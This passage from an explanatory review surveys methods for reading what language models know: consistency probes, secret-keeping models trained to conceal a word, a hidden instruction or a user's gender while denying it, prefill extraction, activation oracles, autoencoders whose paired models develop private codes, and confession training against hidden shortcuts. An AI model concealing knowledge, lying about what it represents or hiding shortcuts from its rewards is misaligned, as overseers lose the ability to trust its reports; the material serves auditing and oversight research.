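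Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. One model had trained on most of the datasets. Across the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. They also put questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt. For one model, this cut the accuracy of its own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%.

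Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can be consistent in this way, contrary to the argument for CCS, which was that few features besides truth would be. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question that contains the word "banana", and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for every other question. Both terms of the loss would then be zero, although the probe would only detect whether a question contains "banana".

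The proof shows that such probes exist, not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews, the unsupervised methods did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and CCS often learned to detect the added word instead. When the prompt included a character's opinion of the review, the methods learned to predict that opinion. In a third experiment, the prompt described the character's views only in general terms, and almost half of the CCS probes still learned to predict her opinion on the relevant examples.

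Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have the same trouble separating what a model knows from what a character it simulates would believe, which is the human simulator problem again. Training a probe without labels removes one reason for it to imitate people, but a person's belief may still be the most prominent consistent feature in the activations.

The quirky models give some support to both sides:

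| Method | Gap recovered, Alice to Bob | Gap recovered, Alice's easy to Bob's hard |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled probe on pairs of answers | 89% | 75% |
| Labelled probe on the prompt alone | 81% | 68% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |
| CCS trained on all questions, including Bob's | not tested | 15% |

CCS rarely followed the model's output when the output was wrong, which is encouraging. But its main attraction was that it could train on questions nobody can label, and it performed much worse when trained on them.

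*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to keep CCS from settling on a distracting feature. *MechELK* (2026) combines several tools, including activation patching, to locate knowledge before extracting it, and reports success in 78.3% of cases where a model's output was wrong or evasive. That figure is a share of cases, so it isn't comparable to a share of an AUROC gap.

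### Models that keep a secret

The questioner already knows what to ask the quirky models, but an auditor often has to find out what a model is hiding. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a "Taboo" model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word appeared in neither the prompt nor the training data, so the model had to infer it from examples of hints.

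Their larger study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), adds two designs. One model receives an instruction in Base64, a standard text encoding, and follows it without revealing its content. The other gives advice suited to a user of one gender but denies knowing the user's gender. A smaller model acts as the auditor and guesses the secret from one exchange, plus whatever a given method extracts from the model being audited.

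When the prompt asked for the secret directly, the most effective methods were to write the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue, or to have it write the user's next message. Neither method reads activations. With them, the auditor identified the hidden instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. They worked much less well for the Taboo word because fine-tuning had strongly suppressed the word in English. Asking for it in another language helped.

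Methods that read activations helped less, because a model can refuse to reveal a secret word without representing it. Cywiński and colleagues conclude that the secret is present in the activations in only a fraction of such refusals, so even a perfect probe would often find nothing. Reading activations helped the auditor more on ordinary requests, such as asking for a hint, because the model has to use the secret to answer them.

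An earlier draft overstated how well these methods worked. The researchers had trained the Taboo and gender models only on material related to their secrets, and the models' activations were biased towards the secret whatever the prompt. The researchers then added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data, which made the Taboo word much harder to extract.

### A second model that answers questions about activations

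A probe answers the one question it was trained on. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a copy of a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them. This is very close to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens, and at each one the researchers add an activation v from the model under study to the oracle's own activation h:

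new h = h + |h| × v / |v|.

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as the vector it is added to. For the open models, the training set has about a million examples. In most of them, the oracle predicts the words before or after the point where the activations were taken. In others, it answers questions about a hidden system prompt or yes-or-no questions about a text.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on the secret-keeping models, although it had never seen activations from a fine-tuned model.

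| Method | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method that reads activations | 4% | 52% | Less than the oracle |
| Activation oracle | 21% | 59% | At least as good as continuing a planted opening |
| Continuing a planted opening | No better than the oracle | Over 90% | Over 90% |

The comparison is a little uneven because the oracle answers directly, while the other methods pass evidence to a small auditor. Still, the oracle does better than earlier ways of reading activations and needs less tuning. It does much worse than a planted opening at revealing the hidden instruction, but the planted opening's advantage might not last. If a model were trained harder to resist such openings, its text alone could fail to reveal the secret.

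An oracle can also succeed without reading anything hidden, by reconstructing the text the model was processing and answering from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate. To rule it out, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the tastes of 100 invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a name. When asked for facts such as the person's favourite food, the oracle was right about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. An untrained version was right about 5% of the time for the open models. The oracle therefore reads some information that is not in the text, but does so unreliably.

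Readers can't tell from an activation oracle's answers which ones to trust. Karvonen and colleagues say the oracle often answers even when its confidence is low. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies oracles fine-tuned to have blind spots for particular concepts, so an oracle's failure to mention something is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

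### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activations

People or other models still have to write answers for much of an oracle's training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces those answers with a test that needs no labels. One model, the verbaliser, describes an activation z in ordinary words. Another, the reconstructor, is given only the description and produces an estimate ẑ of the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser for making the squared distance between z and ẑ small. Anthropic's summary of the work, *natural language autoencoders*, reports that the descriptions became more informative as the reconstructions improved.

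A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the description is true, because the two models can develop a private code. Suppose the verbaliser writes "a sad letter from a sailor" whenever a certain pattern is present, and the reconstructor learns which pattern that phrase stands for. The reconstructor can then recover the activation correctly even if the original text contains no sailor. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that pairs trained together consistently developed such codes in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the truth.

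Evidence from real models supports the same conclusion. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple linear probes classified the same activations better. A description can identify an activation without explaining it, which is the central criticism in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). According to that paper, both models first learn from summaries, written by Claude, of the text before each activation. The method therefore begins with another model's account of what a reader would see, which is also what a human simulator would offer.

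Researchers are now testing whether the descriptions contain anything the model would not report if asked. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by native speakers of nine languages. As a check, it also asks the model directly for the writer's native language, in 32 wordings. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to lightly fine-tuned models and finds that the reconstructions lose little accuracy, so developers could use one autoencoder to look for what fine-tuning has added, including a concealed fact.

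### Rewarding a model for admitting faults

Developers can also train the model to report on its own answers. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes work at OpenAI in which a model answers and then writes a separate statement, called a confession, about whether it did what it was asked. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, so admitting a forbidden shortcut doesn't lower the model's reward. A single reward for the whole reply would encourage the model to hide the shortcut.

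*Split Personality Training* (2026) also uses the model itself rather than an outside reader. It trains a second persona inside the model to reveal what the first one left out, on the theory that the model has direct access to its own internal states.

Separating the rewards removes a reason to lie, but someone still has to judge whether a confession is honest, so a model that admits only what the judge would notice may score as well in training as one that admits everything. A confession also can't include what the model doesn't represent. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of the sum with a memorised last digit, but it might sincerely report that it carried the 1.

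### Whether the answer is there to be read

All these methods assume that some layer already contains the answer. Burns and colleagues state explicitly that the activations should hold enough information for a small probe trained on the right answers to be accurate. This is a safe assumption for a question like "Are cats mammals?"

None of the twelve quirky tasks requires search, where a system's findings depend on which alternatives it tried. Four are factual questions about cities or books, three are judgments about a passage of text, and five are arithmetic. The arithmetic takes several steps, but the steps are fixed in advance, and the prompt supplies a result for the model to accept or reject. The secret-keeping tasks don't require search either. One involves decoding Base64, which follows a fixed table, and the other two involve single facts learned in training.

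A neural network might have the same kind of gap as the program that never examined the second reply to move B, but a probe would still return a number. CCS even penalizes uncertainty, which would be the honest response in this case. If a probe gives both "Yes" and "No" a probability of 0.5, its loss is 0² + 0.5² = 0.25, whereas a confident guess in either direction has a loss of 0. A probe trained on labels has a similar problem unless some of the labels are "not worked out".

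Running the model on each possible answer lets it do new computation, because it processes the claim before the probe reads its activations. A single pass may be enough to check a sum, but it probably isn't enough for a chess move that fails 15 turns later, since Leela's look-ahead seems to fade at about the seventh move. A probe can recover a win that one layer found and a later layer overrode, but if no layer found the win, the probe can only indicate how promising the position looks.

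Even for recalled facts, whether the answer is present in a model's activations can depend on the question. The models that learned about invented people answered more than 80% of open questions correctly, but did little better than chance when Karvonen and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about the same facts. The Taboo model may likewise represent its word when it gives a hint but not when it refuses. An auditor can get round this by giving the model a task that requires the knowledge, then reading the activations. The equivalent for a searching system is to make it search the line in question, but that search produces new knowledge.

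Search also fits poorly with one account of when reading activations is worthwhile. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* argues, from its definition of a better monitor, that reading activations can beat reading the transcript only for secrets that fine-tuning put into the model. The refutation of a chess move is not such a secret, because it follows from the board and the rules, which anyone can see. But a person may be unable to find it, and would then learn a lot from a network that had.

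Researchers could test the assumption directly by training a quirky chess model to say correctly whether a move loses material when answering Alice, but to count only the next capture when answering Bob. They could then sort the positions by how many turns the refutation takes. A useful probe should recover the right answer even when the model is answering Bob, at depths where the model answers Alice reliably. At greater depths, the probe's scores should fall towards chance, and a reporter built on it should say that the model has not worked the move out.
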